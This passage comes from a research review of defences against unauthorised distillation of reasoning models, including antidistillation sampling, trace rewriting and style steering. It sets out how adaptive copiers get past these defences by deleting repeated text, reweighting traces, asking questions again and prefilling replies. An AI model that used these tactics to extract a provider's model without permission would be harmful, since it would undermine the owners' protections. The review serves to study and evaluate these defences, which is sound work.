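| MATH | Product of experts | 60.07% | 9.00% | 12.92% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points, the passive student's by 23 and the adaptive student's by only 5. Reweighting made almost no difference when the teacher was undefended, so its gains came from avoiding the damage done by the defences rather than from being a better way to train in general.

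Product of experts lowered the teacher's accuracy by nearly 6 points, the passive student's by 18 and the adaptive student's by 7. It looks weaker than antidistillation sampling in the passive test and slightly stronger in the adaptive one. But the adaptive students' accuracies differ by only 2 points, with standard errors of 1.46 and 1.19 points, which is too little to show which defence is stronger in that test. Reweighting did help the student less against product of experts, which fits the example above because the quality of that method's traces varies less.

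On MATH, the defences lowered passive students' accuracy by about 6 points and adaptive students' by about 2. A student trained on questions and final answers alone reached 11.25%. The adaptive students of both defended teachers beat that baseline, by 2.2 and 1.7 points, while the passive students did not. A copier who already had the questions and answers would therefore gain from querying the teacher if they used an adaptive student, though these margins are not large relative to standard errors of about 1 point.

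Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a crude filter would work as well as reweighting. They dropped every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or a long run of one token, and trained a passive student on the rest. In a new set of runs, filtering raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points under product of experts. Reweighting all the unfiltered traces gave accuracy 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than filtering did.

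The gap remained when the defences used the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter proxy. After the researchers retuned antidistillation sampling for this proxy, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by 12 points, to 51.70%. Under product of experts, reweighting raised it by 8 points, to 52.94%. Before the retuning, the antidistillation teacher's own accuracy had collapsed, leaving hardly any traces worth learning from. Reweighting therefore made little difference, and the adaptive student scored 1.16%, against 1.08% for the passive one.

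Allouah and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on what leaks. Their adaptive student did not ask new questions, choose which questions to ask or edit any text. A copier who could do all of that could still reweight the results afterwards, or leave them alone if that worked better. Its best strategy would therefore teach the student at least as much, though a careless copier may well learn less.

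### Queries, questions and the interface

Libon and colleagues describe a copier by two numbers and a list of features.

The query budget, $Q$, is the total number of requests the copier can send to the teacher. The data budget, $D$, is the number of different prompts the copier has. Earlier tests did not separate the two, because each student received one answer per prompt. But good prompts take effort to find or write, while another request costs only money, and perhaps requires another account if the owner limits requests.

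The interface profile lists what the service accepts from a customer (such as sampling settings), what the provider does to the text before returning it (such as summarising or shortening it), and whether the customer gets token probabilities as well as text. In this scheme, whatever the copier does on its own computers is unrestricted, because the owner cannot limit it.

Libon and colleagues kept the original experiment's data budget of 5,231 GSM8K questions. They varied the query budget from $D$ to $4D$ and tried two interfaces, one that returned only text and one that also let the customer start the reply. They focused on five strengths of antidistillation sampling, all of which kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher.

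### Deleting repeated text

The weakest copier in the study asks each question once, as in the original test, and deletes repeated text from the answers. Deleting the repetition was enough to lift the student above its undistilled baseline at all five strengths of the defence. The passive student had fallen below that baseline at the higher strengths, which was the best evidence that copiers would gain nothing from the defended teacher.

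Deletion seems to have worked better than Allouah and colleagues' filter, probably because it keeps the useful part of a damaged trace. Many traces solve the problem correctly before the repetition starts, and a filter that discards the whole trace loses that correct work. Libon and colleagues likewise found that dropping every trace with a wrong final answer helped only slightly.

Cleaning worked best when another language model also marked stray words for deletion. That model could only remove words, so it could not contribute reasoning of its own. With this cleaning, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost. Allouah and colleagues' adaptive student used a different method and lost accuracy at about the same rate on GSM8K.

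### Asking again

A copier can also repeat a question when the teacher gets it wrong. This hardly helped when the total number of requests was fixed at $D$, because each repeat left another question unasked. Doubling the budget to 10,462 requests helped much more. At the three weakest settings, the students almost fully recovered, with accuracy close to that of students whose undefended teacher was equally inaccurate because of a higher sampling temperature.

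Ten thousand requests is very few compared with the millions of exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic has described. However, a copier needs some way to recognise wrong answers, and many of the prompts a real copier cares about don't come with correct answers as GSM8K's do.

### The matched-utility budget

Any particular query budget can look arbitrary, so Libon and colleagues base theirs on how many attempts an honest user needs to get a right answer from the defended teacher, which makes more mistakes than an undefended one. If each attempt independently succeeds 70% of the time, the user needs an average of $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, attempts per question. A copier with 5,231 questions should be allowed the same average, or about 7,500 requests in total, which Libon and colleagues call the matched-utility budget. Real questions differ in difficulty, so they counted the attempts each question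 took instead of assuming one success rate.

The budget grows with the strength of the defence, because an owner who makes the answers worse also has to let honest users ask more often, and copiers can use the same allowance. At the higher strengths, students trained within this budget recovered almost completely. Extra attempts made almost no difference when the owner had only raised the temperature, so the recovery again came from undoing the defence's damage.

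Libon and colleagues interpolated these results from the budgets they had tested. Their count of attempts also left out questions that the teacher failed 16 times in a row, so the true budget would be larger. Those questions made up less than a tenth of the total at these strengths. But many honest users would not notice a wrong answer and would never retry. The matched-utility budget therefore works better as a fair rule for tests than as a prediction of how people behave. It still matters to an owner who sets request limits, because the limits have to be loose enough for users who do retry.

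### Letting the customer start the reply

DeepSeek lets customers write the start of the model's answer, and Anthropic did too until it removed the feature from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. When Libon and colleagues fixed one ordinary word at the start of every reply, the students scored about 5 points higher at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the students almost fully recovered at all five strengths of the defence.

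One word can make this much difference because antidistillation sampling changes tokens most easily where the teacher is uncertain. Libon and colleagues measured that uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. The fixed opening lowered the median entropy of the tokens after it at every strength of the defence, so the defence changed fewer of them and more traces reached the right answer. An owner can remove this feature, as Anthropic did, but copiers would still gain from cleaning the traces and repeating questions.

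The weakest setting in this study, $\lambda = 0.0553$, is close to the 0.052 that Allouah and colleagues used on GSM8K. Doubling the query budget would probably eliminate the 5 points of protection that remained after reweighting in their study, although neither study combined reweighting with a doubled budget.

### Later tests

Other adaptive copiers have done less well. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a copier that, before training, discarded the fifth of the traces that were hardest for the student to predict. Against antidistillation sampling, this changed the student's accuracy on GSM8K by between −1.4 and +2.7 points, depending on the strength of the defence. Text that repeats the same word is easy to predict, so the filter probably kept many of the worst traces.

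The same filter helped the student recover more against their own defence, a small trained component that adjusts the teacher's logits. The student gained between 0.9 and 10.4 points. This defence protected the teacher better than antidistillation sampling at all four strengths without the filter, but antidistillation sampling did better at the two higher strengths when the filter was used.

Dao and colleagues also got a very different result with the passive student. When antidistillation sampling left their teacher with 84.0% accuracy, the student scored 55.7%. Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher and student models, but their passive student scored about 34% from a teacher with 82.13% accuracy. The 23 points of passive protection may therefore be largely due to the details of Allouah and colleagues' experiment, and a student that already scores 56% has much less accuracy left to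 recover.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, let the copier keep training the student after distillation by reinforcing its correct answers to maths problems. The table gives two students' average accuracy on three sets of maths problems. The teacher lost about 10% of its original accuracy under the weaker defence and about 30% under the stronger one.

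| Distilled from | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before practice | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before practice | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended teacher | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Weaker defence | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Stronger defence | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For the Qwen student, practice erased the gap between defended and undefended teachers. It also erased nearly all the benefit of having a teacher, since a student that only practised scored nearly as well, at 40.3%. The evidence against the defence is clearer on Minerva, one of the two harder sets, where the undefended teacher still added 2.5 points after practice and the defended ones added 2.4 and 2.3. On MATH-500, the other harder set, the undefended teacher added 1.4 points and the defended ones added 0 and 0.4, a difference of at most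 seven answers out of 500.

The Llama results favour the defence. After practice, the defended teachers' students scored about 6 points lower than the undefended teacher's student and 2 to 3 points lower than the student that had only practised, so the copier would have done better without querying the teacher. The paper suggests that these students may have had a worse teacher, and accepts that antidistillation sampling can sometimes be effective. Its title is therefore too strong for this defence. Neither student's traces had been cleaned or reweighted, so the paper does not show what a copier could achieve by doing both.

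### The authors' position and the untested cases

Savani and colleagues set two goals for their defence. The easier goal is that students should do worse than they would with the undefended teacher. Antidistillation sampling still met this goal against the reweighting student, which scored 5 points lower. The harder goal is that training on the traces "cannot improve performance" on the protected task. The defence missed this goal on GSM8K, where deleting repeated text was enough to raise the student above its undistilled baseline.

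The defence's designers had also argued that copiers would find the distortion hard to reverse because it changes with every token. The copiers in these tests did not need to reverse it, because they deleted the damaged text, gave it less weight or asked for another answer.

The original authors do not seem to have replied to either study. The closest they have come is a paper by Hartman and colleagues, including Savani, which appeared in April 2026, shortly before both studies. Hartman and colleagues try to make a defence's changes harder to notice, which should also make them harder to clean up. But as Libon and colleagues point out, a defence that is hard to recognise is not necessarily hard to defeat. Hartman and colleagues also tested only passive students.

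Both studies used a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion, both far smaller than the commercial models that owners want to protect. Antidistillation sampling was the main defence in one study and the only defence in the other. The tasks were school-level mathematics, where a copier can check a final answer automatically. Checking an essay or a legal opinion is much harder, so repeating questions may help a copier less on such tasks.

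Libon and colleagues did not vary the number of prompts or test a copier with fewer requests than prompts. They also left out services that return token probabilities, which would probably help the copier, and services that summarise or shorten the traces, which might help the owner. Their cleaning methods depend on damage that is easy to find, so a copier would have much less to delete if the defended text read normally.

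## Rewriting the reasoning trace before the user sees it

Editing the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished doesn't change the teacher's weights or how it chooses tokens, so it solves problems as well as before. Commercial providers already do something similar when they show users a summary of the reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah and colleagues tested how well such summaries protect against distillation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the text that GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview released, and the student scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, compared with 3.43% when trained on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, the commercial models' text added at most about 5 points over the same baseline. A student can therefore still learn a great deal from a readable summary, at least on easy problems.

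The defences below edit the trace in ways meant to do more damage to a student. One invented problem will serve to compare them. A baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them and gives away 5 of the rest. How many are left? Suppose the teacher writes:

> Okay, first I need the number she sells. A quarter of 48 is 12, so she sells 36. That leaves 12. Wait, she also gives 5 away. So 12 − 5 = 7.

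### Removing self-talk and putting conclusions first

The gentlest edit comes from Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. Their method, PART, tries to keep everything a person would want to know. An editing model first turns self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" into plain statements. It then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supports it:

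> She sells 36 rolls, since a quarter of 48 is 12. That leaves 12. Seven remain at the end, because she also gives 5 away and 12 − 5 = 7.

People cope well with seeing a result before the working, and mathematicians routinely state a lemma before proving it. A language model can do only limited computation per token, so it often has to write out the working before it can produce the result. A student model that imitates PART's order has to write "36" before calculating it.

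The argument for removing self-talk concerns the size of training updates. At each token, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the student's logits is

$$\sum_i p_i^2+1-2p_y$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$ and $y$ is the token the teacher wrote. If there are only two possible tokens and the student gave the right one 0.9, this comes to 0.02. If the student gave it 0.1, it comes to 1.62. Ding and colleagues found that students give words like "Hmm" and "Wait" unusually low probabilities throughout training, so these words have a disproportionate effect on the updates.

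This explains why removing self-talk changes what a student learns, but not why the student gets worse. If "Hmm" carried no information, removing it could also help, because training would concentrate on the mathematics. A more likely reason is that "Wait" often introduces a check or a correction, and a student that rarely sees the word may check its own work less. Ding and colleagues report results only for both edits together, so it is unclear which one makes the student worse.

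They trained student models on two public collections of reasoning traces, Bespoke-Stratos (17,000 traces) and OpenThoughts (114,000 traces). The table gives average scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Student | Traces | Original | After PART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.40% | 25.89% |
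| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.93% | 42.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 46.01% | 35.83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.80% | 49.76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.76% | 63.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.06% | 43.60% |

The students kept 78% to 91% of the score they would have reached with the original traces. Ding and colleagues give no scores for students before distillation, so the table can't show whether PART removes the benefit of copying, but with losses this small it probably doesn't.

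PART does make extra data less valuable. Increasing the number of traces from 17,000 to 114,000 added 6 points for the 7-billion-parameter student with the original traces, but only about 1 point with the edited ones. The two collections also differ in content, but Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they took samples of different sizes from the larger collection. A student learned less from many edited traces than from a small number of originals.

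OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the smaller collection, and the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter editor on the results to rewrite the larger one. With a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1, the editor adds about 4% to the computation.

### Deleting the sentences that steer the reasoning

TARS (Thought Anchor RemovalS), a method by Hartman and colleagues, deletes sentences like "Wait, she also gives 5 away" first. It builds on work by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a few sentences in a trace, which they called thought anchors, have an outsized influence on everything after them.

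TARS finds the anchors through attention. As a language model processes each token, components called attention heads give a weight to every earlier token, and the weights determine how much information the model takes from each. TARS averages these weights over whole sentences. If $A_{ij}$ is the average weight that sentence $i$ gives to an earlier sentence $j$, the attention that $j$ receives through one head is

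$$v_j=\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{i\in D_j}A_{ij}$$

where $D_j$ contains the sentences more than four places after $j$. Leaving out the nearest sentences matters because they tend to attend to $j$ simply for being close to it.

Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few concentrate it on a handful of sentences. To find these "receiver heads", TARS subtracts the pattern common to all heads and measures the kurtosis of what remains, which is high when a few values far exceed the rest. It selects 32 heads once for each teacher, using 200 sample traces. A sentence's score is its average $v_j$ over those heads. Computing the scores takes one pass of the teacher over the finished trace.

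The attention score has less say in the deletions than this procedure suggests. TARS also sorts sentences by type, using keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively". It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, then other sentences, and the score only settles the order within each type. It never deletes the statement of the problem or the final answer. After two deletions, the baker's trace reads:

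> A quarter of 48 is 12, so she sells 36. That leaves 12. So 12 − 5 = 7.

The arithmetic is intact, but the reader has to go back to the question to find out where the 5 came from.

Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B students of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generally did worse on MATH the more sentences TARS removed. Removing random sentences did much less harm, which supports TARS's choice of sentences. A Llama-3.2-1B student's score hardly changed, perhaps because it was so low to begin with. On MMLU-Pro, none of the three students got worse. With a larger teacher, Gemma-3-12B, TARS lowered a Qwen3-1.7B student's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard problems. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that TARS will fail where a teacher's traces lack the types of sentence it targets.

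They also checked whether students learn the teacher's anchors. On MATH, the correlation between the teacher's and the student's rankings of sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, so most of the agreement existed before the student learned from this teacher.

### Whether a reader can tell

To see how noticeable the deletions are, Hartman and colleagues used the same Qwen3-8B ratings, from 1 to 5, as for antidistillation sampling:

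| Sentences deleted (at most) | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 | 4.42 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 | 3.67 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.16 | 3.01 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 1.06 | 1.96 |

Five deletions do little visible damage, but thirty ruin a GSM8K trace because it is so short that hardly anything remains. TARS never changes the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy is the same in every row and doesn't measure the harm to the explanation.

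A copier might also notice the gaps by measuring perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. On MATH, five deletions raised perplexity by 24% and thirty raised it by 175%, while antidistillation sampling changed it by less than 7%. By this measure, TARS is easier to detect, though its traces stay much closer to the originals in vocabulary and meaning.

Hartman and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the KL divergence between the edited text and normal text is at most $k\,m\ln(1/\gamma)$, where $k$ is the number of separate deletions, $m$ is how many previous tokens affect the next one, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the model gives any token. With ten deletions, an $m$ of 1,000 and a $\gamma$ of 0.00001, the limit is about 115,000. A divergence of 10 can be enough to tell two kinds of text apart almost every time, so the theorem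 gives the defender no practical assurance.

### Rewriting in obscure language

A second language model can also rewrite the whole trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the researchers first asked the model for a version that would be unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct answer. They then automated the search for a better instruction by having DeepSeek-V3.1 propose new ones over five rounds, based on the earlier instructions and their scores. To score an instruction, they fine-tuned three proxy students on 100 GSM8K solutions rewritten with it and measured how much accuracy the students lost on 100 other questions.

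The winning instruction asks for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist will find unclear. Applied to the baker, it might produce:

> Proportional disbursement of the initial aggregate, compounded by a gratuitous transfer, yields a terminal inventory of 7.

The teacher was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, which is about 17 times larger. The last column shows the results for students trained on the final answers without reasoning traces.

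| Data | Student | Normal traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

These losses are far larger than PART's. The teacher's accuracy also rose, from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and by about 22% on MATH, because the rewriter, a larger model, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. An owner whose teacher is already its best model can't expect this gain. When gpt-oss-120b both answered the GSM8K questions and rewrote its own traces, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the Llama-3.2-3B student's dropped from 54.5% to 19.9%.

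### Why the rewrite is a separate step

Xinhang Ma and colleagues tried the simpler approach of asking the teacher to write obscurely in the first place. They used an instruction much like the winning one, and the students stayed within 3% of their normal accuracy.

The larger rewriter can't account for the whole difference, so the second pass itself must matter. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own finished traces, the Llama-3.2-3B student's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 57.7% to 30.2%. A model that is still solving a problem needs its intermediate results in a usable form, and a student can probably learn from whatever the teacher can use. Once the trace contains the answer, a rewriter can obscure or drop the steps without risking a mistake. The one-step instruction also told the teacher to work "step by step", which the rewriting instruction did not.

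Larger rewriters did more harm. With the same teacher, a 20-billion-parameter rewriter brought the student down to 23.6% and the 120-billion one to 8.6%.

The researchers also tested two more capable students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both lost accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, and rewriting harmed them more than antidistillation sampling or DOGe did. Xinhang Ma and colleagues suggest that capable students lose more because they learn the corrupted reasoning better. The GSM8K rows above have a simpler explanation. Their three students lost 24, 49 and 61 points, but all finished between 6% and 14%, so the better ones lost more mainly because they started with higher accuracy.

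### Two words in place of a solution

Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Xinhang Ma and colleagues had released. Across 5,231 pairs, rewriting cut the median length from 240 words to 2, and almost 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. The invented sentence about the baker's terminal inventory is therefore longer than most of the real rewritten traces.

In the GSM8K experiments, the student saw little more than an answer most of the time, which would explain why it did only slightly better than a student trained on answers alone. A student that learns to reply in two words also stops writing out its working, so it may lose the ability to solve problems it could solve before.

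Xinhang Ma and colleagues' own assessment of quality is much more favourable. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewritten traces averaged 3.83, compared with 4.01 for the originals, 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. Both findings can be right, because they concern different datasets and the MATH rewrites may be much longer. But a trace can score well on all three qualities while leaving out most of the solution.

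### Reducing the solution to a skeleton

The method in *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes leaving out steps. The teacher first solves the problem normally, which fixes the answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then reduces the trace to a skeleton, a list of short claims, each listed with the earlier claims it depends on. For the baker, the claims might be that she sells part of the batch, she gives some rolls away, and the remainder is what is left after both.

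Next, a simple program merges claims into blocks of up to four. It joins claims that rest on the same earlier ones, then claims that follow directly from one another, which hides where one step ends and the next begins. Finally, the teacher turns the blocks back into prose. Its instructions call for dense, formal language without full derivations, and rule out linking words such as "first", "because" and "therefore". It copies the answer unchanged:

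> Most of the batch is sold, and a minority of the rest is given away. The closing stock reflects both reductions. Final answer: 7.

With the usual 7-billion-parameter teacher, the students' accuracy changed as follows:

| Student | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.25% to 19.02% | 15.67% to 8.65% | 30.14% to 9.03% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.07% to 5.04% | 8.29% to 4.51% | 15.13% to 7.12% |
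| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.19% to 11.24% | 44.30% to 12.54% | 31.30% to 11.99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 46.24% to 14.73% | 17.78% to 7.12% | 14.41% to 4.52% |

Three of the MMLU-Pro students scored below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so some of them probably failed to give usable answers. Li and colleagues also measured the effect of each stage. On GSM8K, the Qwen student scored 48.30% when trained on the bare skeleton, 29.03% when the skeleton was rewritten in obscure prose, and 11.24% when the claims were merged before the rewriting.

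The published examples of edited traces do not fit this account well. In one, the problem is to count the paws on the ground when half of 12 circus dogs stand on their back legs. The edited trace multiplies 6 by 2 and 6 by 4, then adds the results to get 36, using words like "First" and "Next". It is as easy to follow as the original. If many edited traces are like this, it is hard to see why the Qwen student lost 63 points. Either the published examples are unusual or something else in the data caused the drop.

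Editing roughly doubles the processing time, though antidistillation sampling took at least 1.85 times as long as editing on MATH and MMLU-Pro. Because the skeleton depends on the whole trace, users can't watch the reasoning as the model generates it. PART edits a trace in segments, so a service could release each segment as soon as it is ready.

### What a reader can still check

A correct answer with a distorted explanation is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but it is much less useful to a student learning the method or an engineer who must check the result before relying on it.

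The loss is worst when the answer is wrong. If the teacher forgets the gift and answers 12, a reader of the original trace can see that the 5 never appears, but the vague sentences in the skeleton version could accompany either answer. Li and colleagues say that their method preserves accuracy, meaning that it keeps the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. Their teacher scored 50.82% on MMLU-Pro, so nearly half of its answers were wrong, and the defence is meant to remove the working that would help a user identify them.

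Li and colleagues took the idea from cognitive load theory, which holds that people learn less when the way a lesson is presented takes up mental effort they need for its content. They add this kind of burden to hinder student models. Since the theory is about people, it predicts that the burden will hinder human learners too.

None of these researchers measured whether a person could verify an edited trace. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.5-Instant judge how closely a trace resembled human thinking, and that score fell by at most 6.2%. Hartman and colleagues' "completeness" rating measures whether a trace reaches a conclusion, so a trace with missing steps can still score well. The rubric Allouah and colleagues used for the sampling defences comes closer to measuring verifiability, but they did not apply it to rewritten traces, and a two-word trace would contain almost nothing to grade.

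PART has the best evidence that rewritten traces keep what readers need. Ding and colleagues split the original traces into pieces and found a close match in the edited version for 91% of them, compared with 18% for summaries. They also gave 31 people pairs of traces to compare. Most considered PART's version about as informative as the original, and they clearly preferred it to a summary. Ding and colleagues did not ask them to find a mistake or to solve a similar problem afterwards.

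Even PART removes information that a careful reader might use. In one example from the paper, PART changes "But wait, let me verify this again to be sure" to "Verification is necessary to ensure accuracy", which no longer shows the teacher's uncertainty at that point.

PART leaves readers the most reasoning to check, but student models also learn the most from its traces. This makes sense because the steps that let a person check a solution are largely the ones a student learns from. On GSM8K, the obscure rewrites left students with between 15% and 20% of their normal accuracy, while PART's students kept at least 78% of theirs. These figures are only a rough comparison because the students and tests differ.

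### Copiers who try to repair the trace

A copier may try to undo the edits. Xinhang Ma and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten traces with a program and, separately, used a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. In both cases, the students performed worse than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the defence is robust if many of the traces were only a few words long, because neither technique can restore missing steps.

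The copier was passive in most of Hartman and colleagues' experiments, but in one it asked each MATH question four times and kept the longest correct response. This barely helped against TARS with ten deletions, where a Gemma-3-1B student's score rose from 11.85% to 11.94%. Against antidistillation sampling, it raised the student's score from 7.94% to 10.97%, which was still slightly lower than the score against TARS. Asking again helps when the damage varies between responses, but TARS removes the same kinds of sentence every time. Each figure comes from a single training run.

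A more promising tactic is trace inversion, which Allouah and colleagues mention. A copier trains a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers that a service releases. No test of the four editing defences included it. PART looks especially exposed, because it keeps nearly all the information and a copier would mainly need to put the working back in front of the conclusions. PART's edits are also easy to recognise, because words associated with self-talk fall from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%. A simple count of these words identifies 88% of edited traces with 1% false alarms. Ding and colleagues present this as a way to trace copied models, but a copier can use the same count to find the traces that need repair.

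With the heavier edits, the copier's second model would have to supply most of the reasoning. The protected teacher would then contribute little more than its final answers, which are still useful for problems the second model cannot reliably solve.

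## Altering answers only for suspected copiers

An owner who could tell copiers from customers could alter only the copiers' answers, much as Li and colleagues suggested for DOGe. Ngo and Chattopadhyay designed a defence around this idea, assuming that the owner already has a detector that flags suspicious users. Flagged users get answers in a confusing style, and everyone else gets the teacher's normal output.

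They argue that altering a suspected copier's answers works better than banning the copier or refusing to answer. A banned copier knows at once and opens another account, but one who keeps receiving plausible answers may keep paying for them and discover only after training a student model that the answers were poor training data.

They chose to corrupt style because of a 2025 study by Philip Lippmann and Jie Yang, which found that much of what a student gains from reasoning traces comes from imitating their form. Students learned more from synthetic traces with a uniform layout than from the original reasoning of a stronger model. This suggests that a confusing style might hold students back.

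### Building a style vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B, the teacher in these experiments, has 48. Between layers, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes can change its tone or behaviour without retraining. Ngo and Chattopadhyay adapted a version of this technique that Nina Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024.

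To build a vector, they had the teacher answer 200 questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to use a particular style. Half the questions came from GSM8K and half from ARC, the set of school science questions. They then removed the style instruction, ran the teacher over each question with each of its two answers, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answer. Because both answers now follow the same prompt, the difference between the averages reflects how the answer reads and not what the prompt asked for. At a given layer, the style vector is the mean difference over the $N$ pairs:

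$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar a_i^{\,\text{styled}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{plain}}\big)$$

The length of $v$ depends on the style and the layer, so they divide it by its own length to get a unit vector $\hat v$. When the teacher answers a flagged user, the software changes the activation $x_t$ of each token to

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\alpha\,\lVert x_t\rVert\,\hat v$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers and $v$ was (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8). With $\alpha=0.07$, an activation of (100, 0) becomes (104.2, 5.6), a shift of 7% of its length. The shift is proportional to the activation's length because a constant shift would have too little effect in the later layers, where activations are much longer, or too much in the early ones.

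Producing all the answers and vectors for four styles took less than five minutes. Unlike antidistillation sampling and DOGe, this method doesn't need a proxy student.

### Four styles and a random choice between them

The software steers two layers for each style, with $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and stops after a set number of tokens.

| Style | What the styled answers do | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
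| Scratchpad | Think aloud in informal prose, without going back | 50 |
| Distractor | Discuss an unrelated subject, then solve the problem | 100 |
| Dead end | Reach a wrong answer, retract it and start again | 150 |
| Jargon | Use dense technical vocabulary from several fields | 150 |

The limit lets the teacher return to the problem and finish it. Without it, a distractor answer about a babysitter's pay turns into fragments about "the slow creep of geological forces" and never reaches a result. With a limit of 100 tokens, the same answer goes off topic for a few lines, includes a question about where it was, and then calculates the pay correctly.

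The steered text doesn't always follow the intended style. In one dead-end trace, about changing nappies, the part that Ngo and Chattopadhyay print contains no dead end. It reaches the right answer, expresses doubt about it, and then gives an ordinary solution. Stronger steering can also cause mistakes. In a scratchpad trial with extra steering, the teacher rounded 50/60 of an hour to 0.83 and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

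An owner could get similar styles by adding an instruction to the prompt, but a copier could override it with another instruction. In a small demonstration, a request for plain English cancelled a jargon instruction but not the jargon vector. The evidence is one printed answer for each method, apparently to different questions.

The service also switches styles between requests. It picks each style by combining details such as the user's ID and the time with a secret key. A copier who repeats a question may therefore see a different style each time, which makes it harder to recognise and remove any one pattern. But the copier could also keep the least damaged of the repeated answers. The experiments simulated a single user, with the four styles equally common, and did not include a copier who repeated questions.

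### What the students lost

Four students learned from the teacher's text: Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, the first three lost 9% to just over 11% in accuracy compared with students of the unsteered teacher. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini lost about 10% to 12%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.71%. Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost 6% to 7%. Ngo and Chattopadhyay don't make clear whether these losses are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. The teacher's own accuracy hardly changed.

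These losses are small next to those from rewritten traces, and without the undistilled baseline they can't show whether copying stopped being worthwhile.

A single style sometimes did more harm than the mix. On GSM8K, the distractor style alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by up to 32%, yet it gave the teacher its highest accuracy of the four styles. This may be because the teacher restarts after the digression and solves the problem properly, while the student also learns from the digression. On MATH-500, the dead-end style was generally the most harmful, but the scratchpad style harmed Llama-3.1-8B most. An owner who doesn't know which student model the copier is using therefore can't be sure which style to favour. Mixing the styles avoids having to choose one, but the milder styles then dilute the effect of the stronger ones.

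The effect was much weaker on the multiple-choice tests, ARC and CommonsenseQA. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest that the listed options make the answer easier for a student to find. This would limit the defence to tasks where the student has to produce the working itself, which may be the tasks owners care about most.

### Comparison with antidistillation sampling and DOGe

The researchers also applied antidistillation sampling and DOGe to the same teacher, with Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B as students. Before training the students, they removed answers that looped endlessly or had no final answer. The three defences then protected the teacher about equally well on GSM8K, so style steering's advantages are that it needs less compute and produces cleaner text.

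| Defence | Answers with repetition loops | Answers with no final answer | Time for 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 200 seconds |
| Style steering | 0.50% | 1.03% | 236 seconds |
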